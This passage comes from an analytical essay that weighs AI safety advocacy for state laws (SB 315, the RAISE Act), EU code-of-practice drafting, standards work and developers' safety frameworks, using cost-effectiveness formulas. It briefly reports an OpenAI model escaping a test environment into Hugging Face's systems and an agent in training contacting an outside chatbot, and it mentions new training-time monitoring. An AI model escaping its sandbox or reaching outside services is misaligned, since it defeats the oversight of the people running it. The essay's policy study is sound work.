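By 2026 the template had made the work much quicker. At an Illinois Senate hearing in April, an OpenAI representative said that the three states could help create a national direction on AI safety (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Anthropic said in a statement on the Illinois Senate Democrats' site that it had been the first AI developer to support SB 315. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in late May (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). The governor signed it in July, although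 the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

The advocates seem to have gained more than they lost here. The final law kept the main parts of the California model and the annual outside audits, which TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had argued against.

One more advocate would hardly have affected whether the Illinois bill passed, since both companies supported it and no one in the House voted against it. But the audit clause was disputed, so anyone who helped keep it in may have had a large counterfactual effect on the most useful part of the law. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, was among the advocates who helped shape the bill.

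### The people and the money

Small organisations did much of this work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Encode started with volunteers and a "shoestring budget". Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for a philanthropic fund, judged that Encode could be fully funded with $250,000 to $2 million, and that the Center for AI Safety and the Secure AI Project could each make good use of more than $2 million. These figures are estimates of how much each organisation could use in donations for all its work, not of its budget. None of the groups seems to have published what it spent on any single bill.

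Their opponents have far more money. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with about 100 million dollars. Its donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it wants a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It spent more than 8.1 million dollars opposing Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, in a congressional primary in June 2026, over four times Mowshowitz's highest estimate of what Encode needed.

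Safety advocates now also have large sums behind them. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about 15 million dollars supporting Bores, who still lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' spending on all the primaries at 50.7 million dollars, roughly two-fifths of it on his race.

Over the whole election cycle, AI political committees spent $79 million on 68 seats. At the lower rates in the cost sheet above, the same money would pay for more than 1,000 years of full-time standards drafting. The committees spent all of it on elections rather than on lobbying over particular bills, so the total shows how much each side can spend but not what it costs to pass a law.

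Industry also has more access to officials than civil society does, at least in Europe. In 2023, it had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

### Whether advocacy is neglected

That post, whose author runs a think tank that does advocacy, argues that additional effort does more good when it goes to advocacy rather than research. This claim needs evidence that advocacy is short of people or money.

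The most useful figure here comes from *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a report that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned from Michael Dickens. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, cites "quick estimates" that funding for implementing safety ideas is less than 10 percent of funding for all research. In the main text, Dickens says that he made no serious attempt to estimate the amounts. He asked an AI research tool, which found about twice as much money in research as in policy. He thought the true ratio was higher, because the tool had counted a lot of policy research, and policy work unrelated to extinction risk, as policy.

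Deriving the figure of less than 10 percent from the two-to-one ratio of technical to policy funding requires another assumption, about how much policy money pays for research. A count based on staff pages and LinkedIn profiles found about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in US AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. If technical research receives $100 and policy receives $50, and policy money is divided in the same ratio as staff, advocates get about $11 and policy researchers about $39. Research then receives about $139 in total, so advocacy funding equals about 8 percent of research funding.

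The estimate was therefore plausible for 2025, but the inputs are weak. The staff count came from the head of an advocacy group that was running out of money, who sorted people largely by job title even though some researchers also brief legislators.

It is probably also out of date. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June on fundraising by the nonprofit behind the Public First network. If all $80 million counted as implementation, research would need more than $800 million to keep the share below 10 percent. But money spent on television adverts for candidates does not pay for people to draft clauses or explain them to legislators' staff. Election money is no longer scarce, but people who can do that detailed work may still be.

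The estimate supports moving some effort out of research, but it doesn't show where that effort should go, so it is also no reason to prefer legislative advocacy to standards work. The summary lists "converting technical ideas on safety into enforceable standards" among the neglected projects. A reader who serves on an OECD working group on AI commented that the few safety specialists in bodies such as ISO fit the work around other jobs.

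### What one more advocate can add

Dickens particularly recommends talking to policymakers and writing bills they can sponsor. Many policymakers would support a safety bill but would not draft one. Someone who had helped write such bills told Dickens that few people do this work, and wished that more did.

Safety researchers are not necessarily the right people to do legislative advocacy. Dickens cites a 2009 book on lobbying in which most factors did not predict success, but one of the best predictors was how many former policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. Advocacy groups can hire such people and pay a law firm to turn an outline into legal text. A researcher might contribute more by checking a bill's technical definitions for two weeks than by attending meetings at the state capitol for a year.

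Advocacy work is also easier to redirect than standards committee work, because an advocate whose bill fails in June can propose the same text in another state in January.

### Vetoes, pre-emption and backlash

The most obvious objection to legislative advocacy is that one person can block a bill that many others worked to pass. Several national bodies have to vote against an ISO standard to defeat it in the final ballot, whereas California's governor could veto SB 1047 alone. Dickens replies that SB 1047 came close enough to suggest a win was not far away, and the later passage of SB 53, a weaker law, bore this out. A donor can also spread the risk of a veto by funding work in several states, but a single advocate with one year can't.

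Weak laws might also use up legislators' interest in the subject. Dickens briefly reviewed historical examples and found cases in both directions, but came away thinking that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not. The sequence from California to Illinois fits that view so far, although two years is a short time to judge by.

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is the more serious threat because it could remove all three laws at once. Congress rejected the idea twice in 2025 after opposition from both parties, NOTUS reports. On 11 December that year, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and used federal funding to pressure states (eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

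An advocate should still discount the value of state laws for the risk that Congress overrides them. If the chance of that were one in five each year, the laws would have about a 51 percent chance of surviving three years (0.8³). The loss might be smaller than this suggests, since Congress could copy the states' text into a federal law. Standards are less exposed to this risk because a federal law could refer to the same ISO document that a state law did.

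Backlash is harder to measure. Leading the Future launched two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and its campaign against Bores may discourage other legislators from sponsoring a safety bill. Yet Micah Lasher, who won that primary, also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and in the November elections, most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost.

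Dickens reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones tended to increase public support. He infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, but admits that he has no direct evidence and that people he respects disagree. The inference is shaky because a legislator who feels pressured may react differently from a member of the public who sees a march.

### How laws and standards depend on each other

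Hochul signed the RAISE Act with a memorandum that criticized the original bill for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). TechNet similarly objected that the Illinois audits would force private auditors to make subjective judgments without national standards. Both had other reasons to want a weaker law, but a published standard for judging whether a model is safe to release would have made their objections harder to defend.

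The missing detail also limits the laws that passed. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. Wisor describes a company that does everything it promised and passes its audit, but still has a risky model on the market. Wisor thinks the next step is for outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release. They too would need agreed criteria, which a standard could supply.

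Dickens argues that a lack of standards is not holding back regulation, because nobody is waiting for a standard before writing a law. The argument was right about passing laws, since three states did so without a standard for frontier models, but it is less convincing about enforcing them.

Standards work can be worth much more once a law is likely to pass, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a law alone is worth 2 points of risk reduction, a standard alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 10. The standard then adds 8 points if the law exists and only 1 if it doesn't. If a year on the standards committee raises the chance of getting the standard by ten percentage points, that year is worth an expected 0.17 points when the law has a 10 percent chance of passing and 0.73 points, more than four times as much, when it has a 90 percent chance.

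Before a state has passed a frontier AI law, a spare year is usually better used for advocacy than for standards work. Illinois already requires audits, so someone who wants those audits to find real problems would probably do more by writing criteria for auditors than by lobbying a fourth state to copy the law.

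## Influence over developers' safety frameworks as an alternative

Improving a developer's safety framework also changes what the Illinois auditors will check. Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in under five months of 2026, which gave staff and outsiders more chances to change the text than most standards committees offer in three years. However, a company can remove clauses just as quickly.

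OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

### How people outside a company change its framework

Outsiders have had the most influence when companies had not yet written their own frameworks. In 2023 METR, a small nonprofit then called ARC Evals, developed the idea that a developer should state in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and in January 2026 California began to require them of large developers.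 The idea became binding law in under three years. Most proposals have much less influence, and advisers today have to argue for changes to existing frameworks with the people who wrote them.

Outside groups put pressure on developers by rating them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep advanced AI under control. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, after the company replaced some precise thresholds with vaguer ones. Nobody appears to have shown that a grade led a developer to change its framework. A company can also raise its grade by publishing a policy it already has, which informs outsiders without changing the company's models.

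Ratings may have more effect through recruitment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits who were drawn to Anthropic by a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

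External reviewers depend on a developer's safety framework for the documents they review. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework introduced risk reports, one of which METR reviewed in October 2026, and set out procedures for external review. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. An outsider who wants better reviews could therefore try to persuade the trustees, who don't have a product to release.

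### One change, from proposal to adoption

The best-documented case of an employee changing a framework upset many safety advocates. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, doesn't include that commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite describes pushing for the change for about a year, which puts the start in early 2025.

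Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that pauses alone falls behind and less careful developers then lead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. But Anthropic turned some planned safeguards, including demanding protection against the theft of model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it added the risk reports and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

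The employee thought the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work, and pointed out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise it if competitors made no similar commitments. Many outsiders still saw the revision as a broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

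The risk reports have already given METR something to criticise in public, whereas nobody had ever seen Anthropic carry out the pause. But Anthropic also removed the only clause that required it to stop. For someone thinking of joining a developer, the case is evidence that one determined employee can change a framework in about a year, though colleagues who want weaker rules can use the same route.

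### How OpenAI's commitments have held

OpenAI also revised its framework in April 2025 to reserve the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). The least careful company can therefore lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

The Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached it for cyberattacks. In July, another OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and announced that it would rewrite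 the framework. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power they need.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, and by mid-September the company had released it with stronger safeguards. The framework had an effect, since meeting the threshold led to a pause and expensive new precautions. But OpenAI decided for itself whether those precautions were enough, while it was rewriting the rules.

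Later that month the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, after an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Reuters reported in September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. These decisions seem to have resulted more from incidents and test results than from outside advice, although advisers may have influenced what OpenAI did next.

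One example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced them as part of how the company works. A model and its safeguards now have to pass a review before staff can use the model for ordinary work, and again before the public can use it. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI will halt training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short.

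The weakness of this requirement is that OpenAI judges the evidence itself. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions and a board committee oversees them, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice. Outsiders could make the requirement firmer by writing criteria for what a good safety case must contain, which is similar to drafting a standard.

### What a six-week delay is worth

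On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Their model puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, though they consider that estimate slightly too low. The company postponed one training run, but its researchers kept working on everything else, so they still made most of the progress they would have made otherwise.

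A rule that applies to every model has more effect than one that applies only once. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects that the waits would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, so they don't confirm each other. Still, an employee who can ask for one thing should probably ask for a short recurring wait rather than a longer one-time wait.

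The length of a training delay doesn't measure the work staff do during it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that push the frontier to safety-related projects. If 100 people spend six weeks on those projects, they contribute about 11.5 person-years of work, nearly four times what a full-time standards drafter contributes in three years.

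Nobody outside the company can say who should get credit for the delay. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted it. In July, though, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

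### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models started from the same idea as the companies' frameworks and attached it to a law. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The European Commission's AI Office opened the work on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, among them model providers, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the drafts. The chairs were:

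- Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, for transparency and copyright
- Matthias Samwald, for identifying and assessing risks
- Yoshua Bengio, for technical measures against them
- Marietje Schaake, for governance

They published drafts of the code in November, December and March, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025. The code was ten weeks late, but the process took just over nine months. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the code on 1 August.

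Safety organisations contributed most when their own people helped write the text. Two of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center in Berlin, came from nonprofits that work on AI risk. Other groups sent comments, which the chairs could accept or ignore. Civil rights groups, for example, objected when the third draft dropped large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess, but the final text did not restore it. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access.

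The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. A developer that signs agrees to:

- write a safety framework, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office
- assess each model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control
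- send the AI Office a report on each model before its release
- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified
- protect the model's weights from theft
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm
- not retaliate against staff who report problems

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused, and no large Chinese developer signed at the start. A company that refuses must still show in another way that it complies with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

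The code has changed what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the code and California's law. OpenAI calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so much of the new document probably describes what the company already did. The new framework also lists ISO 42001, a general management standard, among the standards that "inform" OpenAI's approach, though that word commits the company to very little.

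### Speed against staying power

| | A developer's framework | EU code of practice | JTC 21's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a finished text | About a year for Anthropic's version 3.0 | Just over nine months | About three years for the first |
| Covers frontier models? | Yes, one company's | Yes, every signatory's | Only as part of high-risk systems |
| Who settles the wording | The company's leadership | Independent chairs, subject to EU approval | Experts and national bodies |
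| How a developer can escape it | It publishes a new version | It withdraws, but the Act still applies | It shows compliance another way |

The code was written faster than JTC 21's standards, mainly because participants had no votes and the chairs could settle a dispute by choosing a wording. This also made influence very unequal. Thirteen people wrote the text, and nearly a thousand commented on it. A year as a vice-chair was probably worth far more than a year in JTC 21, while a year spent on comments might have been worth less. The AI Office is due to review the code at least every two years, so the next chance to influence it is likely to come in 2027.

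A framework reaches the developer more directly than either of the others, but it may not last. Suppose a clause enters a framework within six months, and the company has a 40 percent chance of removing it at the end of each year after that. Over five years, the clause would be in force for an expected 2.2 years. A standard that takes three years to adopt and is not removed would be in force for two. If a law or a code made removal harder and cut the yearly chance to 10 percent, the clause would be in force for an expected 3.8 years.

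State laws do only a little to stop developers from weakening their frameworks. California lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That makes it difficult to weaken a framework quietly, but Anthropic weakened its own publicly in February.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, because its moral concerns conflict with its financial interests. Karpf also claims that outside monitoring works only if the government threatens serious penalties. This overstates the case for 2026, when companies did delay models without being fined. The argument is still a good reason to prefer clauses that a regulator could later adopt, as regulators did with the frameworks themselves.

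Developers may also write their own standards. OpenAI has announced that it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". If the companies follow through, an employee who helps write the standards could influence several developers at once without waiting for a standards body.

### Whether safety-minded staff should stay

Joining a developer is the most direct way to influence its framework, and the one that divides safety researchers most. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, Bengio (2026), who had chaired one of the code's working groups, argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's belief that it must reach the most powerful AI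 before its rivals, and the same argument about China.

Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. The letter recruits for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars. Leaving for a well-funded laboratory is easier than leaving with no job lined up, and LawZero can't hire everyone.

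People who stay at AI companies often say that someone less careful would replace them. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who are terrified of the systems they are building and feel trapped by this reasoning. The argument is strongest for people with authority. The employee who rewrote Anthropic's framework would have been hard to replace, and a successor might have kept the pause or dropped the risk reports. When many equally careful applicants could replace a junior researcher, that researcher's decision to stay or leave changes less than either side of the dispute suggests.

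Resignations can have a large effect too. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 9 September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to the risk surged in the following days. Other researchers had already resigned with similar warnings. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the difference this time was that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the message.

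Benton left the company's safety team for a job at METR. Benton expects little political will to slow AI down while only the companies can see what they are building, and thinks independent checks are the way to change that. One demand in Benton's post is that safety frameworks meet minimum standards of adequacy, verified by independent assessors. Somebody has to write those standards, and a person who has worked on a framework inside a company would know which clauses a company can satisfy without changing its practices.

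## A worked comparison for one post

Suppose a nonprofit can pay for one post. It could fund a full-time drafter on a standards committee for three years, or an advocate who works on a state bill for one year. This formula puts both on the same scale:

> Value per person-year = (chance the rule arrives in time) × (chance it binds frontier developers) × (risk reduction if it binds) × (counterfactual share) ÷ (person-years)

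The table applies it to the two posts, with inputs invented for illustration.

| | Committee post | Advocacy post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the rule arrives in time | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Chance it binds frontier developers | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Risk reduction if it binds | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Person-years | 3 | 1 |
| **Value per person-year** | **0.001** | **0.0012** |

The bill will probably fail, but if it passes it will very likely bind developers. The standard is more likely to be completed, but less likely to bind anyone if it is. Setting the risk reduction at 1 for both assumes that a binding law and a binding standard would reduce risk equally, so a result of 0.001 means a thousandth of that reduction.

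The shares are easier to judge as changes in probability. The standard has a 15 percent chance of arriving and binding (0.5 × 0.3). A share of 0.02 means that the chance would be 14.7 percent without the drafter, so the drafter's three years of work add 0.3 percentage points. The advocate's year of work raises the law's chance from 11.88 to 12 percent. A drafter could have the same share by making the standard 2 percent more effective instead.

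Advocacy comes out 20 percent ahead, which is far too little to settle the choice when every input is a guess.

### How funders build similar formulas

Foundations have used formulas like this for years. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Calculated Impact* describes one that multiplies the outcome by its probability and by the funder's share of the credit, then divides by the cost. The Hewlett Foundation used it to plan work against corruption in Nigeria. If everything went well, the work could double the incomes of 8 million poor people. The foundation assumed a 25 percent chance of success and credited itself with 10 percent of the result. The expected benefit was therefore doubled incomes for 200,000 people at a cost of 30 million dollars, or 150 dollars each.

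Hewlett expected to supply less than 5 percent of the total effort but claimed 10 percent of the result, because it thought its involvement would draw in others. A committee member's share of the result can also be larger or smaller than their share of the work.

*Assessing Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, also supports splitting the probability into stages. It multiplies the chances that an idea gets onto the agenda, becomes policy and is carried out, because strength at one stage can't always make up for weakness at another. It measures a campaign's contribution as the chance of success with the campaign minus the chance without it. A campaign to limit oil shale leasing in the western United States used this method and estimated that it had raised the chance of success from about one in five to about one in two. That increase of about 30 percentage points is the campaign's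 own estimate, and it covers the work of the whole campaign.

Unlike the formula above, the one in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025), which describes Open Philanthropy's method, includes the number of years the benefit lasts. With the invented inputs, the committee post overtakes advocacy if the standard stays in force more than 1.2 times as long as the law. Hickman also assumes that most good things would have happened eventually, so a grant gets credit only for bringing them forward, by five years unless there is reason to choose another figure. Likewise, if another expert would have added a drafter's clause at the next revision, the drafter should count only the years until that revision.

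A grant for testing paint is the closest published analogue to a standard. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes a project to validate a handheld device that detects lead. Open Philanthropy gave the method a 50 percent chance of becoming a published reference method, then estimated how many countries would adopt it and how much leaded paint they would remove from the market. It assigned 10 percent of the credit to developing the method, since regulators and advocates would do most of the remaining work, and assumed the grant brought that development forward by eight years. It took 80 percent of the credit for the development and estimated a return of about 6,500 times the cost, compared with its usual minimum of slightly over 2,000.

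There is much less to copy for AI policy. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated that $85,000 to $105,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning his congressional primary by one percentage point, and that a win would lower existential risk by 0.02 points. Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the model but checked only the election part. He thought the structure was sound, but noted that the cost of preventing extinction, which is the figure donors care about, is much harder to estimate. Setting the risk reduction at 1 avoids that difficulty only if both posts aim at rules of similar value.

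Base rates would help more than a better formula. Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (2013) reports that a search for research on the returns across many efforts to change policy found none, only the prospect of case studies.

### Changing one input at a time

Small changes in the invented inputs are enough to reverse the ranking.

| Committee post | Value per person-year |
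|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.001 |
| Chance of arriving in time falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| A law adopts the standard, and the chance of binding rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.0023 |
| Both changes | 0.0009 |

Someone who expects powerful AI soon might reasonably use 0.2, which makes the committee post worth a third of the advocacy post. If a law adopts the standard, the committee post is worth nearly twice as much. If the standard is likely to be late but a law adopts it, the two effects roughly cancel out.

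With the other inputs unchanged, the two posts would tie if the standard's chance of arriving in time were 0.6, its chance of binding were 0.36, the drafter's share were 0.024, or the drafter could do the same work in two and a half years. Nobody can estimate the drafter's share precisely enough in advance to tell 0.02 from 0.024.

The drafter's share probably deserves the most attention because there is so little evidence about it. If it could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.05, the committee post is worth between 0.00025 and 0.0025, and the advocacy post's value falls inside that range. Dickens was similarly unsure about the cost of changing one vote, and his highest estimate was ten times his lowest. When he replaced single numbers with ranges throughout his model, the likely cost of a one-point gain ran from 36,000 to 380,000 dollars. He concluded that more research on the cost per vote would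 improve the model most. A prospective drafter could research the share by asking a working group's convenor what the last two or three newcomers changed.

Testing inputs one at a time can make an estimate look more robust than it is. When Open Philanthropy moved each input in the lead paint estimate separately to the pessimistic end of its range, the grant stayed above the funder's minimum return. If all the inputs move together, the return falls from 6,500 to roughly 500, about a quarter of that minimum. That combination is unlikely if the errors are independent, but much more likely if one optimistic person chose all the inputs.

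### A tenth of a person's time

A reviewer who gives 10 percent of their time for three years uses 0.3 person-years, about three times as many hours as the occasional reviewer in the cost sheet. If this reviewer's share is 0.005, a quarter of the full-time drafter's, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.005 ÷ 0.3 = 0.0025 per person-year, two and a half times the drafter's result.

Returns diminish because the first tenth of the time goes to the clauses the person knows most about, and the rest goes to meetings and wording that others could handle. Going from reviewer to drafter takes another 2.7 person-years and adds 0.015 to the share, so each extra year is worth only about 0.0008, which is less than a year of advocacy.

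The nonprofit might therefore do best to combine the jobs. If one person spent a tenth of their time reviewing drafts and the rest on advocacy, three years would yield about 0.0040 in total, compared with 0.0036 for advocacy alone and 0.0030 for committee work alone. This assumes that an advocate working 90 percent of the time gets 90 percent of the results, which may not hold in the last week of a legislative session. It also assumes that someone else writes the drafts.

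Money also has diminishing returns. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that ControlAI, their advocacy group, would have about a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban on superintelligent AI with 50 million dollars a year, and about a 30 percent chance with 500 million. The first 50 million raises the chance by at most 10 percentage points, and each further 50 million raises it by about 2.2 on average.

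Readers sharply criticized those figures in the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, an earlier title for the proposal, asking why the higher one was 30 percent rather than 3 or 0.3. One of the writers replied that two of them had independently guessed similar figures. He had tried multiplying the chances of passing each barrier, but the answer kept falling as he thought of more barriers, so he returned to his gut estimate and lowered it somewhat. Agreement between two colleagues is weak evidence, but the warning about barriers is useful. Anyone using the formula should divide both posts into the same number of steps, or the one they have thought about in more detail will look worse.

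### What the formula leaves out

**Skills and contacts.** Suppose three years on a committee make a person 10 percent more productive for the next ten years, in work worth 0.001 a year. That adds 0.001 to the 0.003 the post produces. People also gain skills and contacts from advocacy, so only the difference between the two gains should affect the choice. If AI takes over most of this work within five years, much of the later benefit disappears.

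**Effects on other options.** If the advocate's bill would raise the standard's chance of binding from 0.3 to 0.7, passing it adds 0.2 to the standard's expected value (0.5 × 0.4). The advocate is responsible for 0.0015 of the chance that it passes (0.15 × 0.01), so the post gains another 0.0003 and is worth 0.0015 in all. Opponents also react. Neyman took 10 percent off in case donations to Bores led the other side to spend more, and Dickens thought that was too little. If an independent expert wins a few arguments in a working group, companies may send more people to the next meeting.

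**Harm from a bad standard.** If a binding standard has an 80 percent chance of lowering risk by 1 and a 20 percent chance of raising it by 1, the average reduction is 0.6 and the estimate for the committee post falls to 0.0006. The chance of a bad standard can also be a reason to join, because an expert who turns a harmful standard into a useful one changes the outcome by 2 rather than 1, from raising risk by 1 to lowering it by 1.

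The chance that a standard arrives in time and the chance that it binds often depend on the same politics. For example, governments might be equally likely to take frontier AI seriously or to ignore it. If they take it seriously, the standard has a 0.8 chance of arriving in time and a 0.55 chance of binding. If they ignore it, the chances are 0.2 and 0.05. The averages are 0.5 and 0.3, as in the original example, and multiplying them gives 0.15. But the actual chance of both is 0.225, which would put the committee post at 0.0015, ahead of advocacy. Multiplying the chance of arrival by the chance that the standard binds *given that it has arrived*, here 0.45, avoids this mistake.

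Errors that affect the estimates for both posts equally distort the comparison less. Hickman reports that Open Philanthropy checked about 1,000 of its staff's predictions, and events they expected to happen about 40 percent of the time happened about 35 percent of the time. A person who is that optimistic about both committees and bills will overstate the value of both posts but still rank them correctly. They could get the ranking wrong if they are realistic about the job they know but too optimistic about the other.

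### Adapting it to research and evaluation

For research, the estimate is for a method instead of a rule, so the first two chances are that the method works in time and that a developer uses it. The risk reduction should be below 1 if only some developers will adopt the method. With invented numbers, the estimate for one year of research that one of four frontier developers would use is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.001.

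If a standard or a law later spread the method to all four, the 0.25 would become 1 and the year would be worth 0.004. Competition for places can greatly reduce the value. If the researcher's replacement would have been 98 percent as productive, only a fiftieth of the 0.05 counts, and the value drops from 0.001 to 0.00002. The same correction applies to a committee seat that has a good second candidate.

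An evaluator works on several models a year. Suppose each assessment has a 0.1 chance of finding a serious problem in time and the developer has a 0.3 chance of fixing it. The fix covers one model for a few months, so it counts as a risk reduction of 0.05, and the evaluator's share is 0.2. Each assessment is then worth 0.0003, and four in a year are worth 0.0012. This estimate counts only problems that a developer fixes, so it leaves out the value of informing legislators or showing researchers that a test doesn't work, which may be a large part of an evaluator's value.

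### When to keep or leave the seat

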